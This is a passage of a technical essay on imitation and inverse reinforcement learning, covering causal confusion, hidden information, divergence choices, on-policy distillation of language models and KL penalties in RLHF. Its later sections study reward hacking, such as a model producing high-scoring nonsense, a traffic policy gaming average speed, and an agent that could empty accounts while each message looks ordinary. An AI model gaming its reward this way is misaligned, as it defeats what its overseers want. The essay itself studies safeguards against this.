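Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Reversing both, as in the first two rows, changes that length very little. Any pair (p, R) gives the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three explanations add only a line or two to a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest possible.

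Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is longer than any of these because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and it affected chocolate more than wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a reasonable account might be shorter than they expect. It would still need to be shorter than explanations that add almost nothing to the length of the policy.

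People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. T-REX also relies on one, that people give higher rankings to the outcomes they want. A ranking is itself behaviour, and a rater who wanted to lose but ranked outcomes in reverse could have produced the same ranking. The assumption is very safe, but more demonstrations, practice or a different divergence can't replace it.

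### Following the wrong cue

A clone can match the demonstrator's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on.

Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps in every 1,000, and the light is on whenever the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after braking ends, so it agrees with the driver on 99.8% of steps. But a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off never brakes.

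*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The braking and the light are linked in the demonstrations because the driver sees the hazard, but that link no longer holds when the network takes over.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simple tasks by adding the previous action to what the learner could see. The clones then needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with the extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove, it covered about half the distance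 (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Matching marginals online exposes the problem, because a car that fails to brake will soon reach states the driver never reached. GAIL recovered from the misleading input on Hopper after about 1,500 episodes, but it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a single network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then try different subsets to find which inputs the demonstrator used. This needs only tens of episodes on Hopper. To score each subset, they either ask the demonstrator about states where the candidate policies disagree or measure the true return of whole runs. Measuring returns worked better, but it requires a reward signal, which imitation learning is meant to work without.

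Rankings don't remove the danger either. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward models relied on the wrong features even when trained on many human-style comparisons. T-REX could fail in the same way.

### When the demonstrator knows more

In the cases so far, measuring the marginals on the learner's own runs would have shown that they differed from the demonstrator's. When the demonstrator acts on information hidden from the learner, the marginals can match perfectly and the learner can still miss what the demonstrator wanted.

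Suppose a demonstrator knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the learner can't see where it is. Over many runs, the demonstrator opens each box half the time. A learner that chooses by tossing a coin has the same distribution over what it sees and does, so every f-divergence is zero, but it finds the prize only half as often. The return guarantee doesn't apply because the reward depends on the prize's location, which the comparison leaves out.

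If opening a box reveals its contents, the demonstrator always sees a prize afterwards and the learner sees one half of the time, so a discriminator can tell their states apart. If the learner gets a second try, it can learn to open the other box when the first is empty. If nothing ever reveals the contents, no amount of data or practice helps, and the learner needs a better sensor.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study the case where the learner can gradually infer the hidden fact. In their test problem, one of five arms is correct in each run. The demonstrator knows which and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after every pull it gets a noisy hint about whether the arm was correct.

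A clone that uses its history to choose actions can infer the wrong answer from its own past actions. During training, every past action came from a demonstrator who knew the answer, so it was strong evidence of what the answer was. When the clone acts by itself, it treats its first random guess as equally strong evidence.

Suppose a demonstrator pulls the correct arm 96% of the time and each of the other four 1% of the time, and hints are right 70% of the time. The learner guesses arm 1, and the hint says it is wrong. A learner that knows the guess was its own updates only on the hint, so its probability that arm 1 is correct falls from 20% to about 10%. A clone also treats the guess as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds of arm 1 against each other arm by 0.96/0.01 = 96. It ends up 91% sure of arm 1 despite the hint, and will probably pull it again, which adds more false evidence.

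In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, learners of this kind could repeat their first guess for 2,000 steps, and they were right in one run out of five, no better than chance. This happens when a pull counts for more than a hint, so a small change in either noise level can turn complete success into complete failure. A learner that discounted its own past actions matched the demonstrator whenever the hints carried any information.

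They also prove a general version for long runs. The average loss of a method that matches rewards along the learner's own runs, such as GAIL, depends only on its eventual error. Their bound for cloning adds up all the errors, including the early ones, and they show that some problems reach that bound. On a HalfCheetah task with a hidden target speed, the clone's performance fell sharply when it was given five steps of history, while DAgger, which trains on the learner's own states, did not decline as sharply.

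These results assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lets it change and derives bounds on the loss for that case as well.

### Discriminators that look at the wrong thing

In adversarial methods, the discriminator can also rely on the wrong cue. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can recognise the learner by its clumsy movements. Once the learner moves like the demonstrator, the discriminator can only tell them apart by details irrelevant to the task.

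They trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. Then they added two blocks that played no part in the task. These are the approximate scores out of 200 for a strengthened version of GAIL and for their own method, TRAIL:

| Task | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the block with two others on the table | 30 | 180 |

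The GAIL discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It gave those demonstrations scores close to 1, but classified 25 new ones as the learner's. General regularisation can't easily prevent this, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to assess the lift.

TRAIL constrains the discriminator using the first ten frames of each episode, before anything useful has happened. If the discriminator correctly classifies at least half of these frames as the demonstrator's or the learner's, TRAIL trains it in the opposite direction on them until it no longer relies on the cue that distinguished them.

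The extra blocks are a problem only because data is limited. The demonstrator's and the learner's blocks start from the same distribution, so with enough demonstrations there would be nothing to memorise. But Żołna and colleagues also changed the colour of the gripper between the demonstrations and training. The two image distributions then don't overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whatever the learner does. Neither more footage of the same gripper nor another f-divergence on the same images would help.

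TRAIL coped with the new colour because a person had specified that differences in the opening frames don't matter. This is a small piece of information about intent, and it would be wrong in a task where the starting position mattered. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) tries to train the discriminator to rely on features with a stable link to the demonstrator's behaviour. It defines spurious features as those that don't generalise beyond the training set, so if the gripper is always the same colour, that colour would be hard to rule out as spurious without outside knowledge.

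### Demonstrators who teach

People showing someone how to make coffee act differently than they would alone. They may open a cupboard to show where the spare coffee is, or leave the pot on the hot plate too long to show what to do when that happens. A learner that matched these demonstrations would open the cupboard every morning and sometimes leave the pot on the hot plate too long.

Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on a similar mistaken assumption, that the demonstrator is doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model demonstration as a game in which the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. They prove that performing the task as well as possible is generally not the person's best strategy.

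"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially considers every split of value between the two equally likely.

A person who simply performs the task makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 in total. The robot infers that paperclips are worth more than staples, estimates the value of a paperclip at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, the demonstration is worth only 1.00, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.04 on the demonstration and gains 3.2 from the robot's output.

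Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a navigation task. A direct path to the best spot taught the robot where that spot was and little else. A detour past two good spots taught it more about the rewards. A learner that matched the detour's state marginal would make the detour every time.

With more demonstrations, the robot would only reproduce the lesson more accurately. It has to distinguish a lesson from a performance, even though the same movements could be either. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises a practical objection to relying on teaching. For complicated robot tasks, a near-optimal performance may be easier to give than an optimal lesson, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns.

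### Rare events disappear in averages

Suppose the demonstrator never enters a harmful state, while the learner spends 0.1% of its time there and otherwise behaves identically. At γ = 0.99, if each visit lasts one step, that is an average of one visit every ten runs. The table gives the divergence between the marginals, first exactly and then as estimated by a classifier with its logits limited to between −10 and 10, the limits that Ghasemipour and colleagues used. The last column is the difference in the learner's reward between an ordinary step and a harmful one, using −log(1 − D) for Jensen-Shannon:

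| Divergence | Exact value | With limited logits | Reward lost on a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.00035 | 0.00035 | 0.69 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.0090 | infinite, or 10 with the limit |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalise a harmful step as much as missing one ordinary step. Reverse KL forbids the harmful state, which fits Ke and colleagues' argument that it fails more safely than forward KL. But limiting the logits makes the penalty finite, so one harmful step would be worth taking if it raised the learner's log density ratio by 0.1 on more than 100 other steps.

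The bound on lost return still holds here, but it is weak because it is proportional to the range of the rewards. If the total variation is 0.001, an ordinary step gives a reward of 1 and a harmful step gives −10,000, then the demonstrator averages 1 per step and the learner averages −9.0. The loss is 0.001 times the range of 10,001, as the bound allows. The bound covers any bounded reward, including one with catastrophic penalties, but for such a reward a total variation of 0.001 is far too large.

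Reverse KL also barely penalises a learner for leaving out rare behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator spends 0.1% of its time braking in emergencies and the learner never does. If nothing else differs, reverse KL is 0.0010 and forward KL is infinite. The learner may not even have an example to copy, because a set of 200 independent state-action pairs has only an 18% chance of including any emergency braking. More data helps with these omissions, and a different divergence helps with whichever error it penalises, but neither gives the learner information about how much harm an error causes.

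Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, measured harm separately from reward. On HalfCheetah, they counted one violation for each step where the action was too large, and the demonstrator averaged 548 violations per run. GAIL recovered 95% of the demonstrator's return but committed 392 more violations per run than the demonstrator, so its actions were too large on about 94% of steps.

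This was a poor match, however. If the two policies' shares of violating steps differ by 0.39, the total variation between their marginals is at least 0.39. The imitator scored close to the demonstrator but behaved very differently, and an accurate estimate of the divergence would have shown this.

Shao and colleagues address this by telling the learner which steps count as violations and penalising it for committing more than the demonstrator did. One version of this method recovered 81% of the return on HalfCheetah, and another recovered 99.7% on Hopper, both with no excess violations. The demonstrations supply the acceptable number of violations, but a person has to define what a violation is.

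### Other agents respond

Matching also assumes that the rest of the world behaves as it did during the demonstrations, but other people may change their behaviour when they discover how the learner acts.

In one example, two drivers take turns crossing a narrow bridge, so each earns 0.5 per step on average. If one ever pushes in, the other blocks the bridge for good, so neither does, and the demonstrations show only turn-taking. A learner that copies one driver can match the demonstrations perfectly and still give way to anyone who pushes in. An opponent who notices this can then earn 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100 instead of 50 at γ = 0.99.

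Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study this problem for demonstrators in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. They measure how much a single player could gain by deviating from the learned policies. If the demonstrators visit every state and the learned policies match their state-action marginal exactly, no player can gain by deviating. If some states go unvisited, the possible gain can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the length of the game, even with a perfect match.

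Matching states alone can fail even when the demonstrators visit every state. In one example, two players move through three states together. Under the learned policies, they spend the right share of time in each state but coordinate their actions badly, so each averages −1 per step instead of 2/3. The loss comes from the same ambiguity as in the ring of cells example and occurs even without a clever opponent.

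Games where each demonstrator's strategy is best whatever the others do are an exception. With n players, rewards between −1 and 1, and an average cloning error of ε (the sum of absolute differences between action probabilities), no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)². For two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gain of 20. In other games, a tiny error can completely change an opponent's best response. Bergerault and colleagues show that computing the smallest gain consistent with a given matching error is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch.

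More recordings of polite drivers don't help. Nobody in them pushes in at the bridge, so no divergence between the marginals can measure how the learner would respond to someone who did. The learner needs either demonstrations of that response or practice against opponents who try to exploit its behaviour. Setting up that practice requires knowing what both sides want.

### Staying close as a safeguard

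Despite these failures, there is a good case for matching behaviour when the goal is uncertain. The bound on lost return holds even for goals that nobody has written down, whereas a learner that maximises a guessed reward has no such guarantee if the guess is wrong.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimism. They cite a theorem that for any policy, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. The theorem compares the learner with the best policy, whereas the matching guarantee compares it with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's behaviour is acceptable, nearly the same behaviour in the same circumstances usually is too.

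A learner can combine the two approaches by maximising a guessed reward while keeping its marginal close to the demonstrator's. The guarantee still holds however bad the guess is, but keeping the marginals close limits how much better the learner can do than the demonstrator, as well as how much worse. A tight limit would have ruled out T-REX's odd trick on Q*bert and most of its genuine improvement on Breakout.

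For rare harms, reverse KL is a better limit than total variation. Suppose a demonstrator spends 0.001% of its time in a harmful state. If the reverse KL between the learner's and demonstrator's state distributions is at most 0.001, the learner can spend at most about 0.04% of its time there. Pinsker's inequality converts the same limit into a bound on total variation, which by itself would allow about 2.2%. A learner near the reverse KL limit could still visit the harmful state almost 40 times as often as the demonstrator, so how tight the limit should be depends on how bad the harm would be.

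## Does the same account hold for language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) treat this as a decision process in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text.

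Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so a state's marginal is the probability of that prefix times a weight for its position:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) γᵗ × Pr(prompt) × π(y₁|prompt) × … × π(y_t|prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where y₁ to y_t are the t tokens written so far.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a task, is behavioural cloning. It raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. The token losses add up to −log π(y|x) for a whole answer y to a prompt x, so fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the demonstrator's distribution over answers to the model's.

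### Mistakes that stay in the text

During fine-tuning, the model always continues text that a demonstrator wrote, but when we use it, it continues its own text. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being one that no demonstrator would have written there. Then 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one such token, and the model must continue from a prefix unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and disagree about how much harm it does.

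On robots, the usual remedy is to match the demonstrator's states as well as its actions. For text, an explicit state-matching term adds nothing under forward KL. The log ratio of two prefix probabilities is the sum of the log ratios of their tokens. The token at position i (counting from zero) therefore counts once in its own right, with weight (1 − γ)γⁱ, and again in every longer prefix, with total weight γⁱ⁺¹. The second weight is always γ/(1 − γ) times the first, so

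KL(ρ_E(s) || ρ_π(s)) = c × γ/(1 − γ)

where c is the average KL between next-token distributions that cloning minimises. In general this is only an upper bound, and it is loose when the learner can undo its mistakes. A language model can write "that was wrong", but the mistake stays in the state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove an equivalent result for any two policies, so it holds for both directions of KL.

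A simulated robot could learn from a single demonstration because the right actions led it back to familiar states. This also doesn't happen in text. Once an answer differs from every demonstration by a single word, all its continuations are unfamiliar, whether good or bad, so an exact comparison of prefixes doesn't distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a blunder.

### On-policy distillation

It still matters who writes the prefixes on which we compare two models. In distillation, the demonstrator is another language model, usually a larger one called the teacher, and the learner is called the student. There are four simple combinations:

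| | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the prefixes | Forward KL over whole answers | Not a KL over whole answers |
| Student writes the prefixes | DAgger's loss | Reverse KL over whole answers |

The methods in the bottom row are forms of on-policy distillation. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea from DAgger in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student answers a prompt, the teacher gives next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), allows any divergence and any mixture of student-written and fixed answers.

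The GKD experiments used a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters as the teacher and models with 77 to 800 million as students. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD's improvement over the initial student was 2.1 times that of standard distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school mathematics. On summarisation, the smallest student performed better after on-policy GKD on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, than after standard distillation on the whole dataset with summaries.

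The best divergence depended on the task. Students trained with reverse KL followed general instructions much better than those trained with forward KL, but forward KL did well on mathematics, and versions of Jensen-Shannon did best on translation. For summaries, the choice of divergence made little difference when the student always wrote its most likely token.

Reverse KL has since become the default, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). A common implementation samples one token at a time and gives the student the reward

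log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) attributes this version to the company Thinking Machines Lab. This version resembles AIRL's reward but needs no discriminator, because both models' probabilities can be computed exactly.

#### What the teacher has to supply

DAgger's queries are slow and expensive if the demonstrator is a person, but a teacher model can score every position of a finished answer in one pass. The only data the student needs is prompts, though the method also requires an existing good teacher and access to its probabilities.

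At each position, the sampled version needs one number from the teacher, while the full KL needs one for every token in the vocabulary. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compromises by using the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. This requires little data, but if the teacher's most probable token isn't among the 16, the loss at that position doesn't include it.

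A teacher model's guidance can also get worse as the student's answer goes on, a problem that *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls supervision fidelity decay. A human driver who takes over a car on the grass steers back to the road, but a teacher model predicts a likely continuation, which for a faulty proof may be more faulty reasoning. One response is to show the teacher the reference solution. In on-policy self-distillation, which *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes, the teacher is the student model with the solution added to its prompt. The teacher then has information that the student lacks, so the student may learn to sound sure of steps it has no way of finding.

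#### Ignoring what comes next

Most implementations treat the student's prefixes as fixed during each update. The update therefore trains the student to match the teacher's choice of next token without accounting for how well the student can continue after that token.

Suppose a teacher starts a proof with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time. The student can learn to copy the rest of the proof perfectly after B, but after A its reverse KL on the rest cannot fall below 3, however long it trains. Updates that treat prefixes as fixed lead the student to choose A 90% of the time. Minimising the reverse KL over whole answers would lead it to choose A only 31% of the time, because that objective also counts how the first token affects later divergence.

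*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) uses rewards to address the same problem. It gives more weight to a teacher's token if the student's expected reward from continuing alone after that token is higher than usual. Unlike pure distillation, this requires a reward signal.

### Inferring a reward from written answers

If people wrote the demonstrations, we can't get their next-token probabilities and have to work from samples. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared cloning with GAIL and IQ-Learn in this setting. They fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on summarisation, mathematics and translation.

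GAIL was hard to train. With T5, it had to start from a model already trained by behavioural cloning, and with PaLM 2 it was very difficult to stabilise. One cause is reward bias, which is worse here than on robots because a language model can end its answer at any point. With positive rewards, the model often wrote until it reached the length limit, and the quality of its summaries fell. Adding the cloning loss to GAIL's objective helped.

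IQ-Learn was more practical. Wulfmeier and colleagues write its loss as

−log π(a|s) + λ (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s'))²

averaged over the demonstrations. This is again cloning with a penalty on the implied reward, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

On English-to-German translation with 285 million examples, cloning scored 32.3 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. IQ-Learn scored 34.6 with λ chosen on validation data. Even λ = 0.05, a very light penalty, gave 34.8. Gains on the other tasks were smaller, though IQ-Learn's answers were usually more varied.

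Wulfmeier and colleagues motivate these methods by the state-matching term that cloning leaves out. (They call the divergence in that argument reverse KL, but it is forward KL in the terms used here.) For text, the state-matching term is a fixed multiple of the cloning loss, so it can't explain the gains. IQ-Learn uses the χ²-divergence, for which the equality doesn't hold, but a simpler explanation is that the penalty prevents overfitting. Cloning overfitted on the translation task and on small summarisation datasets, and IQ-Learn resisted this where an entropy bonus did not. Weight decay, which let behavioural cloning match ValueDICE on robots, would be an informative comparison.

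Letting the model generate its own text during training barely improved task scores but increased variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a small gridworld in which the agent sometimes slips off its path. Access to the environment raised IQ-Learn's success rate by more than 11% when the agent could return to the path, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't, as in text generation.

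The inferred rewards contain some information about quality. When IQ-Learn's training also included some of the model's own answers, its total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summary score and 0.43 with BLEU. Both correlations were about zero for a cloned model. For mathematics, where only the final number counts, IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.17.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) goes further and recovers a reward for every token from an ordinary fine-tuned model. It argues that fine-tuning is formally equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective. The equivalence is easy to see in the loss above, since removing the penalty leaves only cloning. But the recovered reward depends on how we choose V, which the demonstrations don't determine.

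### Judging the answer instead of the text

Inverse reinforcement learning is more useful when the demonstrations are incomplete, as in the many datasets that contain expert answers without the reasoning that led to them. A model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer through an enormous number of different chains of reasoning, and computing the cloning loss for the answer would require summing over all of them.

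*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum with a method called RARO. A policy reasons and then answers, and a critic is given only the answer. Different chains of reasoning that end in the same answer therefore lead to the same state for the critic, which can't happen when we compare whole texts.

One language model acts as both the policy and the critic. The critic receives two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and must pick the expert's answer or declare a tie. It gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly and a smaller reward for a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a smaller reward for a tie.

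The tie option prevents the policy from getting random rewards when it matches the expert. At that point, an ordinary critic can only guess, and its guesses determine the policy's rewards. If the critic gets 0.55 for declaring a tie, one of the values Cai and colleagues tested, it scores higher by doing so than by guessing, which yields 0.5 on average. Every answer from the policy then gets the same reward.

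They trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), general mathematics (DeepMath) and poetry. The table gives accuracy for the first two, and for poetry the percentage of poems that another language model, GPT-5, preferred to the expert's:

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
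| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | n/a |

RARO beat every method without a program to check answers. It came closest to training with such a program on Countdown, where a critic can check an answer with simple arithmetic, and fell further behind on DeepMath, where checking may be as hard as solving. In both cases the critic can succeed by judging correctness, so these results are weak evidence about whether RARO matches a distribution. Poetry is a better test, since a perfect imitator of the expert poets should win about half of the comparisons, and RARO won a quarter.

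RARO depends on its stabilising tricks. On DeepMath with the smallest model, it reached 41.3%. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers that keeps the critic from forgetting, and to 36.9% with a critic that judged one answer at a time. Both results are below the best baseline's 37.7%.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a verifier. The discriminator compares human answers only with model answers that have passed the verifier, so it can't succeed just by detecting wrong answers and has to detect how people write correct ones.

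#### Choosing what counts as the same state

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the steps of a solution. Two proofs of the same lemma are different prefixes, but they leave the reader in the same position. The method lists the intermediate results in a reference solution and rewards the model for each one it reaches. If the model reaches the final answer by another route, it gets full credit for the results it skipped.

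They say this isn't marginal matching, because the model doesn't have to spend the same share of its text on each step as the reference does. The method would approximate ordinary imitation if every token of the reference were treated as an intermediate result, and it would be reinforcement learning on success alone if only the final answer counted.

Any practical comparison of two models' long texts depends on which differences the critic or the designer ignores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so even two samples from the same model will hardly ever be identical.

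### Guarding against reward hacking

Developers also use divergences to limit how far training changes a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. Too much of this training produces nonsense that the reward model scores highly, which is an example of reward hacking. To guard against this, developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities and those of the model it started from.

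Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether a penalty on marginals would be safer. They assume a base policy whose behaviour is acceptable, and a proxy reward that has correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and let G̃ and G be a new policy's gains over the base policy in average proxy reward and average true reward. Their theorem is

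G ≥ (1/r) × [G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence between the new and base state-action marginals.

To prove this, write the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, the error has mean zero and standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new marginal can shift the error's mean by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any remaining proxy gain must come from the true reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the error can account for at most 0.3 of the proxy gain, so a gain of 0.4 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.125. A gain of 0.2 does not guarantee any improvement, because the error could account for all of it.

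The penalty can be too conservative. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy increases both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

They also prove that penalties on action probabilities have no such guarantee, whatever f-divergence we use, because small changes can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the base policy leaves a good state for a permanently bad one with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy does so with probability 2%. With γ = 0.99, the average KL between their action choices is only 0.0013, but the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. The KL between the marginals is 0.058, about 44 times larger.

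This theorem fixes the size of the penalty before we choose the discount factor. If we sum the action KL over a run instead of averaging it per step, the trajectory inequality applies, so the penalty can't vanish while the marginals grow more different. But the penalty may be much stricter than necessary.

#### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five problems where optimising the proxy does damage. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed, and a policy trained on it parks a car on the slip road for ever so that traffic on the motorway can flow. To estimate the marginal divergence they train a discriminator, as GAIL does. These are median true rewards over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

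| Problem | Base policy | No penalty | Action χ² | State-action marginal χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action | n/a |

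The marginal penalty had a clear advantage in the tomato gridworld and in insulin dosing, where slightly lower doses add up to dangerous glucose levels. In traffic the advantage was small, and a penalty on state marginals alone scored −2.18, worse than the action penalty. In pandemic control, the marginal penalty closed only about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The marginal penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, but choosing the best strength still required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

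RLHF offers no comparison between the marginal and action divergences. They are identical if we treat a whole answer as one action. If we treat each token as an action, their KLs are still equal once we sum the action KL over the answer. The χ² version of the penalty scored slightly higher than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

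Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once language models hold long conversations and use tools. With KL, whether they differ depends on how we define the state. If the state is the full transcript, the probabilities of the tools' replies cancel in the ratio, and the two penalties remain equal. They differ if many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the contents of a database or a bank balance. A marginal penalty could then penalise an agent for emptying accounts much more often than the base policy does, even if each of its messages looked ordinary.

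### A good start and many authors

Robots usually begin adversarial training with random movements, whereas language models already produce fluent text, and most of these methods rely on that fluency. GKD's students had already been fine-tuned, so the teacher had reasonable answers to correct, and GAIL needed to start from a cloned model. But the starting model doesn't have to be good at the task. RARO's had 2% accuracy on Countdown, which was evidently enough for the critic to reward some of its answers.

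A text dataset also has many authors, who may want different things. Suppose 70% of the doctors who wrote the demonstrations recommend surgery for some condition and 30% recommend waiting. A model that matches them perfectly recommends surgery to 70% of patients, chosen at random. It can still be consistent within an answer, because the state includes everything it has already written. In the two-state world, the learner failed to reproduce the coin-tossing demonstrator's pattern only because it couldn't see its own past.

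A model too small to represent both opinions may blend them under forward KL or settle on the majority's under reverse KL, but neither divergence depends on which doctors are right. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* describes a partial solution for distillation in which each prompt goes to a teacher that specialises in its domain, which prevents a mathematics teacher and a poetry teacher from giving the student conflicting training signals. This doesn't help when two doctors disagree about the same patient, because somebody still has to decide whose advice the model should follow.
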